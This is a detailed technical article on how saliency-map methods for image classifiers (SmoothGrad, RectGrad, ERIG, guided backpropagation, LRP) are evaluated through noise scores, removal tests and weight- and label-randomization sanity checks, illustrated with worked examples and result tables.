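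Saliency maps can differ between networks and still be accurate for each one. Woerl and colleagues make this point about SHAP, which scores each pixel by its average contribution in combination with other pixels and had the lowest ratio, 0.39. A method that accurately identifies what each network relies on would also show most clearly how the networks differ.

So a map affected by any of the four causes can still be right about its model, but it is a poor guide to something else the reader may care about more, such as the effect of a visible change, the features useful for the task, or what another network would do.

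### What averaging removes

For the rippled function above, SmoothGrad gives a more useful number than the gradient. The derivative has a standard deviation of about 7.1 across nearby inputs. Averaging over 50 noisy copies with $\sigma = 0.1$ reduces the standard deviation to about 1.0. With more copies, the average derivative approaches 1, the slope of the line the function follows.

The same averaging makes the map less faithful if the network relies on a pattern fainter than the noise. Suppose a classifier recognizes a fabric by a weave whose brightness varies by 0.02. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 hides the weave in every copy, so the averaged map mostly shows how the network responds to images without a visible weave.

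The recommended noise is strong enough to make this a practical concern. In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20 percent of the signal level significantly reduced classification accuracy. Some of the averaged gradients therefore come from noisy copies that the network assigns to another class. Bykov and colleagues suspect this is part of why SmoothGrad works, because gradients are strongest near the boundary between two classes.

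Their own method, NoiseGrad, adds noise to the network's weights instead of the image and averages the maps from the altered networks. To compare the two, they placed handwritten digits on photographs, with each kind of background equally common for every digit. The background therefore gave the network little help in identifying the digit, so overlap with the digit is a fairer test here than on ordinary photographs. The table gives averages over 256 images.

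| Maps | Overlap with the digit | Faithfulness | Change under small perturbations (lower is better) | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.73 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.63 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.53 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.58 |
| Both combined | 0.84 | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.57 |

SmoothGrad made the maps steadier and more plausible, moving much of their weight onto the digit, but it did not make them measurably more faithful. The faithfulness score rose by 0.005, while the standard deviation across images was about 0.16. By the Gini index, the plain gradient's maps were the sparsest of the four, and in that sense "cleaner" than SmoothGrad's.

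Averaging also changes what a map describes. A SmoothGrad map describes a blurred score function, and a NoiseGrad map describes a group of similar networks. Woerl and colleagues average over independently trained networks to learn about the data. Using 30 networks raises the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5 times. This approach suits a researcher who asks which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumor will grow, but not a developer with one network to debug. If half of the networks recognize a dog by its ears and half by its paws, the average map marks both, although no single network uses both.

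### What thresholding removes

Kim and colleagues propose to stop the noise on its way back through the network. Their method, rectified gradients or RectGrad, lets a derivative through a unit only if the unit's activation $a_i$ times the arriving derivative $R_i^{l+1}$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$R_i^{l} = \mathbf{1}\big[a_i^{l}\,R_i^{l+1} > \tau\big]\;R_i^{l+1}$$

The threshold is a percentile of these products, computed separately for each layer. For example, if four units have activations 1, 0, 2 and 0.5, and the arriving derivatives are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and 0.3, the products are 0.4, 0, −1 and 0.15. A threshold of 0.2 lets only the first derivative through, while a threshold of 0 also lets the last one through, as guided backpropagation would. At the pixels, the method multiplies the result by the input and drops negative values. With a threshold of 0 in every layer, it is therefore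 the same as guided backpropagation times input with the negative values dropped.

The maps are strikingly clean because the rule deletes most of the signal. When Kim and colleagues compared their method with others, they set the threshold at the 98th percentile, so the rule kept only 2 percent of the products in each layer. Contributions that are too small to matter alone can still matter together. If 98 units contribute 0.02 each and two contribute 0.5 each, the rule keeps the two and discards 1.96 of a total of 2.96, or 66 percent.

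The choice of percentile also determines how a viewer interprets the explanation. On photographs of cabbage butterflies, maps thresholded between the 80th and 90th percentiles highlighted the butterfly together with flowers or grass. Above the 95th, they highlighted mainly the spots on the wings. Kim and colleagues suggest that the spots may have been most influential, but a network that also relied on the flowers could produce the same sparse map at a high enough threshold.

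*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* argues that RectGrad avoids a known fault of guided backpropagation, which partly reconstructs the image regardless of the network's decision. The paper points out that the mathematical proof of this fault rests on assumptions RectGrad doesn't meet, but a method can share the fault for other reasons. The paper's better evidence is that RectGrad maps changed when images were altered slightly to make the network predict another class.

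### A method and a noise score from the same paper

Myana and colleagues try to reduce noise without discarding derivatives. At each step of integrated gradients, from the black image to the real one, the output changes by some amount $\delta f$, which the method in effect divides among the pixels in proportion to the gradient. An existing variant called IDGI uses the squared gradient. The new method, entropy-regularized integrated gradients or ERIG, applies a softmax to the squared gradients:

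$$E_i = \sum_{k} w_i^{(k)}\,\delta f^{(k)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

Here $g_i$ is the derivative for pixel $i$ and $\tau$ is a temperature, set to 3 in most tests. A high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, while a low one puts almost all the weight on the pixels with the largest derivatives.

The paper also introduces a noise score for maps, so the same three people propose both the method and the scale on which it wins most clearly. The score comes in two versions, each adapted from an existing way to estimate the noise in photographs. One passes a small filter $S$ over the map $A$, which has $H$ by $W$ pixels, and averages the squared results:

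$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{36\,n}\sum_{p}\big[(S * A)(p)\big]^2, \qquad n = (H-2)(W-2), \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix}1&-2&1\\-2&4&-2\\1&-2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The sum runs over the $n$ pixels $p$ that don't lie on the map's edge. The squares of the filter's nine entries add up to 36, so dividing by 36 gives the right variance if the map is pure independent noise. The other version cuts the map into patches and finds the main patterns they share. It removes the strongest patterns one by one until the mean strength of the rest equals their median, then treats what is left as noise. Myana and colleagues report $-\log_{10}\sigma^2$, so a higher score means a cleaner map, and one extra point means a tenth of the variance.

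Unlike the Gini index, the filter responds to how scores are arranged. For the 4 by 4 map with a bright left half, every filter result is 0, so $\sigma^2 = 0$. For the checkerboard, every result is 8 or −8, so $\sigma^2 = 64/36 = 1.78$. But the filter does not separate noise from fine detail. It gives zero for a straight vertical or horizontal edge but not for a diagonal one, and a single bright pixel raises the noise estimate even if the model uses that pixel.

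Myana and colleagues compared this score with five complexity measures: two kinds of entropy, the Gini index, the size of a JPEG file relative to the raw data, and the error that JPEG compression introduces. They computed maps with six methods on six networks, giving 36 combinations. The rank correlation between the filter's noise score and the JPEG ratio was 0.57, signed so that a positive value means agreement on which maps are cleaner. Without ERIG, it fell to 0.36. No complexity measure had a correlation with the noise score above 0.66 with ERIG or 0.43 without it.

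They conclude that file size and the other complexity measures don't measure noise directly. As evidence, they report that the noise score agrees much better with two measures of how much a map changes when the image changes slightly (0.91 and 0.92). Without ERIG, the agreement is still 0.84 and 0.86.

However, both sides of that comparison depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying a map by 10 makes it move 10 times as far and lowers its noise score by 2 points, without changing the normalized picture. The third stability measure corrects for scale, and its correlation with the noise score was only 0.52, or 0.17 without ERIG. Myana and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement to scale. Much of the strong agreement could therefore also come from scale alone.

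Scale matters for ERIG's own result too. Suppose four pixels have squared derivatives of 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0.

| Weights | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixels 3 and 4 | Pixel 2 after min-max scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDGI | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.33 |
| ERIG, temperature 3 | 0.267 | 0.250 | 0.242 | 0.32 |
| ERIG, temperature 30 | 0.252 | 0.250 | 0.249 | 0.33 |

After min-max scaling, all three maps would look almost the same. Yet the differences between pixels are a tenth as large at a temperature of 30 as at 3, which cuts the variance a hundredfold and adds 2 points to the noise score. A user can improve the score by raising the temperature whenever the squared derivatives are small compared with it. In the paper's experiments, the score rose steadily with temperature.

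ERIG led the next-best method by 6.7 to 10.5 points, which means the variance of its noise was at least five million times smaller. On the network ResNet101, its score of 16.8 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 0.000000004. If the output rises by 1 between the black image and the real one, that standard deviation is less than a thousandth of the average pixel's attribution. This suggests that typical ERIG maps are almost flat before normalization, although Myana and colleagues report that the weights concentrate at the steps where the output changes quickly. A noise score computed after normalization would show how much of the lead is due to scale.

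### Do cleaner maps do better on removal tests?

The paper presents its results for noise, file size, removal tests and overlap with the object in separate tables. For ResNet101, these measures agree little when compared side by side. Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred image instead of a black one, and guided IG follows a path that avoids large gradients.

| Method | Noise score (higher is cleaner) | JPEG ratio | Insertion | Deletion (lower is better) | Accuracy-information | Overlap with object |
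|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 6.6 | 0.396 | 0.395 | 0.388 | 0.684 | 0.078 |
| IDGI | 9.4 | 0.279 | 0.492 | 0.321 | 0.657 | 0.021 |
| Blur IG | 6.6 | 0.387 | 0.310 | 0.430 | 0.635 | 0.064 |
| Guided IG | 8.0 | 0.327 | 0.381 | 0.577 | 0.550 | 0.045 |
| SmoothGrad | 10.1 | 0.493 | 0.183 | 0.514 | 0.401 | 0.129 |
| ERIG | 16.8 | 0.267 | 0.489 | 0.327 | 0.661 | 0.162 |

(The accuracy-information score comes from an insertion test that starts with a blurred image and tracks accuracy against how much of the image's information is back.)

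Guided IG is cleaner than integrated gradients by both measures, with a higher noise score (meaning less noise) and a smaller file. But it does much worse on deletion (0.577 against 0.388, where lower is better) and slightly worse on insertion. SmoothGrad has less noise than integrated gradients and overlaps more with the object, but its insertion score is less than half as high (0.183 against 0.395) and its files are the largest in the table. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing, because SmoothGrad here averages plain gradients, which differ from integrated gradients in other ways.

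All six overlap figures are low, partly because they average over many thresholds, and high thresholds leave almost no pixels. Judging by the pixel accuracy of nearly empty masks, the objects cover about 37 percent of these images. A map that marked every pixel would therefore have an overlap of about 0.37, higher than any of the methods achieved.

A single pair of methods can be an exception, so the table compares all six, ranked by their published averages. It gives the rank correlation of each cleanliness measure with each of the three removal tests, with signs set so that 1 would mean cleaner methods always did better.

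| Network | Small file: insertion, deletion, accuracy-information | Noise score: insertion, deletion, accuracy-information |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.77, 0.54, 0.37 | 0.14, 0.20, −0.26 |
| EfficientNet | 0.83, 0.09, 0.37 | 0.60, 0.66, 0.54 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.94, 0.66, 0.83 | 0.54, 0.54, 0.49 |
| ViT-Base | 0.83, 0.77, 0.77 | 0.60, 0.49, 0.54 |
| EVA-02 | 0.83, 0.66, 0.71 | 0.49, 0.54, 0.37 |
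| DeiT3 | 0.77, 0.60, 0.71 | 0.43, 0.49, 0.37 |

Compressibility partly tracks the removal tests, most closely for insertion. It tracks them better than the purpose-built noise score does in 16 of the 18 comparisons, so the score's closer link to gradient noise doesn't make it a better guide to faithfulness. Myana and colleagues themselves warn that low noise doesn't guarantee a faithful map.

Six methods are too few to draw firm conclusions from these correlations. Two unrelated rankings of six items have a correlation of at least 0.77 about one time in 20, at least 0.54 about one time in seven and at least 0.37 one time in four. Tiny differences between methods can also change the result a lot. On EfficientNet, Guided IG, ERIG and IDGI have almost equal JPEG ratios, between 0.320 and 0.322. If those three had come in the same order as on the other networks, the correlation would have been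 0.60 instead of 0.09.

The results on the six networks aren't independent confirmations either, because the same methods were tested on each. ERIG and IDGI both use squared gradients, and both have small files and good removal scores almost everywhere. Without these two, compressibility has an average correlation over the six networks of 0.60 with insertion, 0.30 with accuracy-information and −0.20 with deletion. On every network, Guided IG makes smaller files than integrated gradients and blur IG but does worse than both on deletion and accuracy-information.

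The most direct comparison comes from a variant of ERIG whose temperature falls along the path instead of staying at 3. On ResNet101, this raised the noise score from 16.8 to 19.8, meaning that the noise variance fell almost a thousandfold. Whether the cleaner map was also more faithful depends on the removal test: insertion improved from 0.489 to 0.535, but deletion went from 0.327 to 0.673, which is twice as bad. On the other five networks, the variant had more noise than the original.

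### How far removal tests can act as judge

In a removal test, the score can drop merely because the altered image is unfamiliar to the network, a problem directly relevant to noise. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, points out that deleting pixels creates fine, sharp patterns that tend to severely impair a network's performance wherever they fall.

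How widely a map scatters its highest scores affects how strange the image becomes when those pixels are deleted. Deleting 100 pixels as a 10 by 10 square creates a border 40 pixel sides long, while deleting 100 isolated pixels creates borders totaling 400, and so ten times as much sharp detail. A noisy map may therefore do well on deletion just because the pixels it removes are scattered. This could also help explain why, in the experiments by Samek and colleagues, destroying regions of SUN397 images at random lowered the classifier's score more than destroying them in the order given by the gradient map.

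Grabska-Barwińska proposes a control for this. Instead of tracking the score, her test removes pixels until the prediction changes, then records how much of the image's signal it had to remove:

$$e(x, s) = 1 - \frac{\lVert x_s\rVert_2}{\lVert x\rVert_2}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $s$ the map and $x_s$ the image when the prediction changes. The test then repeats the removal with a map $\xi$ that the same method produced for a different image, and takes the difference $e(x,s) - e(x,\xi)$. If removal starts with the least important pixels, a good map should allow more removal before the prediction changes. Suppose the prediction changes after 70 percent of the signal is removed using the image's own map, and after 50 percent using the other image's map. The map's score is then 0.2 rather than 0.7.

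The borrowed map is about as scattered as the right one, so sharp detail should harm the network about equally in both runs. But in ordinary photographs the object is usually near the center, so a borrowed map will often cover it too, and the difference between the runs will then understate how good the right map is. Both runs also use images unlike anything in the training data.

Removal tests don't reliably agree. Across the six methods that Myana and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between insertion and deletion ranges from 0.43 on MobileNetV4 to 0.94 on ViT-Base. On MobileNetV4, guided IG came second on insertion and last on deletion. Pixels interact, so some disagreement is expected, but it means the choice of test can change which method ranks first in a paper.

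How a test removes parts of an image also matters. Myana and colleagues also used FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds assembled from separate parts such as beaks and wings. One of its tests deletes one part at a time and checks whether the map's scores rank the parts by their effect on the output. SmoothGrad came last on insertion for all six ImageNet networks, but first of six on two of the three FunnyBirds networks. The type of removal may not be the only reason, since the images and networks also differ. Another reason is that the test adds up the scores within each part, so noise in individual pixels largely averages out.

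Retraining the network is one way around the problem of strange images. In a remove-and-retrain test, experimenters delete the highest-ranked pixels from all training and test images, train a new network on the result and measure how far its accuracy falls. The new network has learned from images with holes, so holes alone no longer disrupt its predictions. But the map describes the original network, not the new one. Suppose two regions of each image contain the same information about the class, and the original network used only one of them. A faithful map marks that region, the experimenters delete it, and the new network learns to use the other region with no loss of accuracy. The faithful map would then get one of the worst possible scores.

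## Randomizing the weights and the labels

Changing the image causes problems for removal tests. Randomization tests change the network instead. The experimenter computes a map, destroys what the network has learned, and computes the map again. If the map stays the same, it can't have been showing what the network learned.

Suppose random weights (−1, 2, 1) replace the weights (2, −1, 0) in the three-pixel model, with the same image (1, 3, 5). The gradient changes from (2, −1, 0) to (−1, 2, 1), and gradient times input changes from (2, −3, 0) to (−1, 6, 5). A map that shows the brightness of each pixel is (1, 3, 5) both times. It fails the test, even if it looks sensible, because it doesn't use the weights.

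### Two ways to destroy what a network has learned

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The weight-randomization test replaces some or all of the trained weights with random values. In its main version, cascading randomization, the experimenter starts at the output layer and works down toward the image, randomizing one more layer or block at each step. If $\theta$ stands for the trained weights and $\theta^{(k)}$ for the weights after step $k$, the test records

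$$s_k = \text{sim}\big(E(x;\theta),\; E(x;\theta^{(k)})\big)$$

where sim is a similarity score such as rank correlation or SSIM. Plotting $s_k$ against $k$ shows how far down the randomization has to go before the map changes. Starting at the top makes the test strict. The output layer turns the network's features into class scores, so after the first step the predictions are already guesses, and one would expect an explanation of the score to be different too.

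In the other version, the experimenter randomizes a single layer and keeps the trained weights in all the others. This shows how much the map depends on that layer alone. The cascade can't show this after its first step, because the layers randomized in earlier steps stay randomized.

For photographs, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They randomized it in 17 steps, one block of layers at a time. They replaced the filter weights, the biases and the batch normalization variables (batch normalization rescales activations inside the network). The new values came from a normal distribution without its extreme tails, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

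They also tested two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. The trained networks reached test accuracies of 99.2 and 98.7 percent on the digits, so they had learned something that randomization could destroy.

The label-randomization test randomizes the training labels instead of the weights. The experimenter shuffles the labels, so that a picture of a shoe may be labeled "coat", and trains a new network on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained the small networks until they predicted the shuffled label for more than 95 percent of the training images. Because these labels were unrelated to the pictures, the networks could only memorize them, and they did no better than guessing on new images. The test then compares these networks' saliency maps for new images with those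 of networks trained on the true labels.

Here both networks are trained and fit their training data, but only one has learned a real relationship between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the maps are the same for both networks, they evidently explain nothing about how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

### How the methods did

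The table summarizes the results for both tests.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Map stays the same | Map changes, but most of the digit still gets positive scores |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Outline stays, signs change | Outline stays, signs change |

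Guided Grad-CAM maps also stayed the same when the weights were random. The single-layer version of the test gave similar results to the cascade.

In one example, Adebayo and colleagues tested guided backpropagation on an X-ray from a contest on estimating children's ages from their bones. They computed one map from a trained Inception v4 network and another from a copy with completely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a developer who had loaded the wrong weights file could not have detected the mistake from the map.

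The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input are harder to interpret. Viewers could still make out the bird in the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights. The maps also remained similar to the originals when measured by rank correlation without signs, SSIM and HOG correlation. But the rank correlation with signs fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

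On Inception v3, the signed rank correlation was the same for the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, so by that measure the three methods depended equally on the weights. The case against gradient times input and integrated gradients, which kept the bird's outline, therefore rests on how their maps look and on similarity measures that can stay high when attributions change sign. This is strong evidence against judging these maps by eye, but weak evidence that the attributions themselves don't depend on the model.

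Grad-CAM's result also depends on the measure. Adebayo and colleagues report that its maps changed, but on Inception v3 they were among the most stable by SSIM, along with those of guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM. The window size may partly explain this stability. After enlargement, each cell of a Grad-CAM grid is much wider than 5 pixels, so a 5 by 5 window often contains an almost flat patch, and two flat patches of similar brightness have a high SSIM.

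Other networks gave similar maps. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, applied gradient times input to VGG-19, and the bird in their example stayed visible whichever single layer they randomized. In VGG-16, LRP maps kept the bird's outline after several blocks had been randomized in the cascade. Gupta and Arora also trained a network on MNIST with shuffled labels to more than 98 percent training accuracy, and a handwritten 3 was still visible in its gradient times input map.

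### Why the outline of the image survives

Multiplying the gradient by the input makes the shapes in the image show up in the map whatever the weights are. Suppose one pixel's value is ten times another's, and random weights give both pixels gradients drawn from the same normal distribution around zero. The pixel with the larger value then gets the larger absolute score 94 percent of the time. If its value is only twice as large, this happens 70 percent of the time.

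In this example, each score is equally likely to be positive or negative, and each new set of random weights redraws the signs. The signed rank correlation can therefore fall to zero while the picture barely changes, because a map in absolute values shows only the part that comes from the image.

Adebayo and colleagues tested this explanation without a network. They multiplied ImageNet photographs by random vectors $u$ and $v$ in place of gradients and compared $x \odot u$ with $x \odot v$. The image dominated both products, even when the random vectors differed drastically. They concluded that methods of this kind could return mostly the input when the gradient is as noisy as it usually looks.

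The same argument applies to integrated gradients with a black baseline, which also multiplies by the input, and to LRP with the $\epsilon$ rule wherever that rule matches gradient times input. The effect is strongest on images with many zero-valued pixels, such as MNIST digits.

### Edges that come from the architecture

A convolutional network can also produce outlines without any multiplication by the input. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that has a single convolutional layer, applies ReLU and adds up the results. In one dimension, with the filter (1, −2, 1), the output is

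$$f(x) = \sum_i \text{ReLU}(x_{i-1} - 2x_i + x_{i+1})$$

Let $a_i$ be 1 if the unit at position $i$ is active and 0 if it isn't. Each pixel affects three units, so its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = a_{i-1} - 2a_i + a_{i+1}$$

The gradient depends on the image only through which units are active. The table shows the gradient for a row of pixels that jumps from black to white. The calculation assumes that the row continues with zeros on the left and ones on the right, to avoid boundary effects.

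| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter result | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The gradient is zero except at the step, where its values are −1, 2 and −1. In a flat region, neighboring units are all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, so the gradient changes too.

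(This calculation follows the paper in counting a unit with an input of exactly zero as active. Software often counts it as inactive, which would give 1, −2, 1 at positions 2 to 4. That also marks the step.)

Many random, untrained filters with both positive and negative weights would also mark the step in this example, though with different values. A filter with only positive weights would not mark it, because every unit would stay active and the gradient would be the same everywhere.

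Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar may happen when many convolutional layers are stacked. The effect can't dominate in Inception v3, because the plain gradient's maps changed under randomization, but it could still make maps from different networks look somewhat alike. Shared edges might explain why, in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, the maps of the clothing and digit networks had a high SSIM but almost no rank correlation.

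### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. One of the simplest subtracts the value of each pixel's left neighbor from the pixel's own value. For the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, it gives 1 at the fourth position and 0 elsewhere. It uses no network and no training data, so randomizing the weights or the labels does not change its output.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the output of an edge detector with saliency maps of the same photographs and found it strikingly similar to some of them. When they multiplied a photograph by its detected edges, the result looked much like a guided backpropagation or guided Grad-CAM map.

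An edge detector can seem to explain a prediction. If a picture captioned "junco" shows the outline of a bird with a clear beak and eye, a viewer will probably accept the outline as the reason for the prediction. Adebayo and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias.

Guided backpropagation maps resemble the output of an edge detector, but not completely. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) compared guided backpropagation maps from a trained VGG-16 with the output of the left-neighbor detector. The detector marked every horizontal change in brightness, but the guided maps left out parts of the background. Something in the trained network must have determined which parts were left out, so guided backpropagation does more than detect edges.

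### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie and colleagues explain the clean look of guided backpropagation as a partial reconstruction of the image, caused by the rule that blocks negative derivatives during the backward pass and by the small filters of convolutional networks.

In a small example, a patch of two pixels has values (1, 0), and the four filters applied to it are (1, 2), (1, −2), (2, 1) and (2, −1). Each filter gives a positive result on this patch, so all four units are active. The next layer combines their outputs into scores for two classes, A and B, using different weights for each class.

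| | Weights on the four filters | Gradient on the patch | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 1, 1, −1, −1 | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Class B | 1, −1, −1, 1 | (0, 2) | (3, 1) |

The gradient adds the filters with positive weights and subtracts those with negative weights. For these two classes, it gives vectors with a cosine similarity of 0. Guided backpropagation adds only the filters with positive weights. Its vectors for the two classes have a cosine similarity of 0.95, and both point roughly in the direction of the patch.

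This happens because a unit is active only if its filter points broadly the same way as the patch. Adding up active filters reinforces that shared direction, while their other components tend to cancel. With many random filters, the cancellation is almost perfect. If the weights of a filter $w$ are independent and normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $c$, its average contribution for a patch $y$ is

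$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w^T y > 0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

This is a rescaled copy of the patch. Overlapping patches add up to approximately the whole image if they have similar overall strength. The class weights affect only how strongly each filter counts, and guided backpropagation keeps only the positive weights, so they don't change the average direction. In the ordinary gradient, positive and negative class weights cancel on average, leaving noise.

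Small filters matter because a good reconstruction needs more filters when each filter has more inputs. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three color channels, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of 1,000 filters are enough for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, every unit in the first layer receives the whole image, so a good reconstruction would need far more units. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 64 filters gave clearer pictures than a random fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units, even though they shrank the image to 64 by 64 pixels for the fully connected network.

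The theory also fits the results in deeper networks. With random weights, guided backpropagation on VGG-16 reproduced the fine details of a cat photograph, while the gradient gave random noise. DeconvNet produced noise in a simple random network but a recognizable image once max pooling was added. Pooling tends to select active units, so the derivatives flow back mainly through them, much as in guided backpropagation.

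For 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues chose two classes at random and measured the distance between the maps for the two class scores of a trained VGG-16. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps barely changed.

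### The layers that guided backpropagation does use

Guided backpropagation maps do depend on some of the trained weights. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left all later layers random, as in a step of the cascade. The map lost more of the background as more convolutional layers received trained weights. But once the convolutional layers up to the first of the last group had them, loading trained weights into the remaining layers, including the fully connected ones, hardly changed the map.

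They also randomized one layer at a time. Randomizing the first convolutional layer made the map blurry. Randomizing a middle one gave a clean map that included much of the background, and randomizing a late one gave a clean map without the background. The early layers evidently matter most.

This conflicts with the finding that guided backpropagation maps stay the same all the way down the cascade. The likely reason is a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) report in *When Explanations Lie* that they confirmed the bug, which kept the maps of guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM identical when the early layers were randomized. It may also have affected the X-ray comparison, which randomized the early layers too.

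The main criticism still holds after the correction. The later layers combine features into a decision for one class rather than another, and guided backpropagation maps barely depend on those layers. The maps may show which details of an image get past the early filters, but they don't show why the network scored "junco" above "robin".

### How positive shares lose the later layers

Some versions of LRP also produce maps that ignore the later layers, but for a different reason. LRP's second rule, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, passes relevance down only along positive contributions. In the notation used for LRP above, with $z^+$ meaning $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise,

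$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+}\,R_j$$

Each layer therefore multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector.

A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a layer has two units, and each passes 75 percent of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 25 percent to the other:

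$$Z = \begin{pmatrix}0.75 & 0.25\\ 0.25 & 0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

The explanation for class A starts with all relevance on the first unit, and the explanation for class B with all relevance on the second.

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| 3 | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.44, 0.56) |
| 5 | (0.516, 0.484) | (0.484, 0.516) |
| 10 | (0.5005, 0.4995) | (0.4995, 0.5005) |

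The two explanations start as opposites, but after ten layers they look the same. In a real network each layer has its own matrix, so the relevance settles into an uneven pattern that depends mainly on the layers closest to the image. If $C = c\gamma^T$ is the product of these matrices, then for any relevance vector $v$ from the later layers, $Cv = (\gamma^T v)\,c$. The later layers can only multiply the fixed pattern $c$ by a number, and normalization removes that number, except possibly its sign.

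Negative entries can prevent this convergence. If each unit passes 125 percent of its relevance to the unit below it and −25 percent to the other, the total is still conserved, but after five layers the two explanations are about (4.3, −3.3) and (−3.3, 4.3), so they have moved apart.

In simulations with matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that products of non-negative matrices converged to a single direction, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications. Convolutions slow this convergence because small filters mix only neighboring positions. To measure convergence in trained networks without changing the weights, they started with two random relevance vectors at a late layer, passed both back through the earlier layers, and computed their cosine similarity at each layer. For LRP with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999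 even in a network with only six layers.

They also computed maps for the correct class and for a random class on 200 ImageNet images. The affected methods gave almost identical maps for the two classes, with an SSIM very close to 1, while the SSIM for the other methods was between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly the same, so they didn't distinguish evidence for the cat from evidence for the dog.

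The proof covers this LRP rule and two related methods, deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation. It doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which isn't a fixed chain of matrix products because it blocks different derivatives for different starting vectors. It also doesn't cover LRP with the $\epsilon$ rule. When that rule reduces to gradient times input, negative contributions stay in the calculation and the maps don't converge. LRP can therefore pass or fail depending on the rule.

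Keeping a few negative contributions doesn't always prevent convergence. LRP still converged with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, a common setting. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$, it converged less on VGG-16, but its maps were noisier. RectGrad, with the recommended threshold at the 98th percentile, also ignored the later layers, although *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* had argued that it avoids the fault of guided backpropagation.

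The best evidence for the explanation comes from DeepLIFT, a method that propagates the differences between the network's activations for the image and for a reference image. Of the modified methods Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT passed. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each affect the other. When the researchers removed this interaction, DeepLIFT's maps converged too, as the explanation predicts.

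A mixed version of LRP uses a rule with negative contributions for the final, fully connected layers and the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ rule for the convolutional layers. When Sixt and colleagues randomized the weights of VGG-16, the method's maps changed mainly in how strong some regions were, while the details within those regions stayed the same. The method might appear to pass the check because its maps changed, but a viewer who took those details as evidence for the class would still be wrong.

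They suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because the images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet usually contain objects of only one class. If a picture contains only a cat, a map that ignores the class still highlights the cat. It is also easy to blame a strange map on the network when nobody knows what the correct map would be.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) objects that such theories describe known behavior but predict nothing new. It proposes that maps from modified backpropagation represent the input information used in the decision, rather than a score for each input. It also points out that such maps have helped to detect spurious correlations. A map that ignores the later layers could still do both, because a shortcut such as a hospital tag may already stand out in the early ones. But readers could then no longer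 treat brightness as a measure of how much a pixel mattered to a class.

### What follows from failing or passing

Adebayo and colleagues limit their claim to particular uses. A method whose maps don't depend on the weights is unsuitable for debugging a model or explaining what it learned, and one whose maps don't depend on the labels is unsuitable for explaining how inputs relate to labels or finding unusual examples in the training data. They describe their work as a step toward more rigorous evaluation, "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

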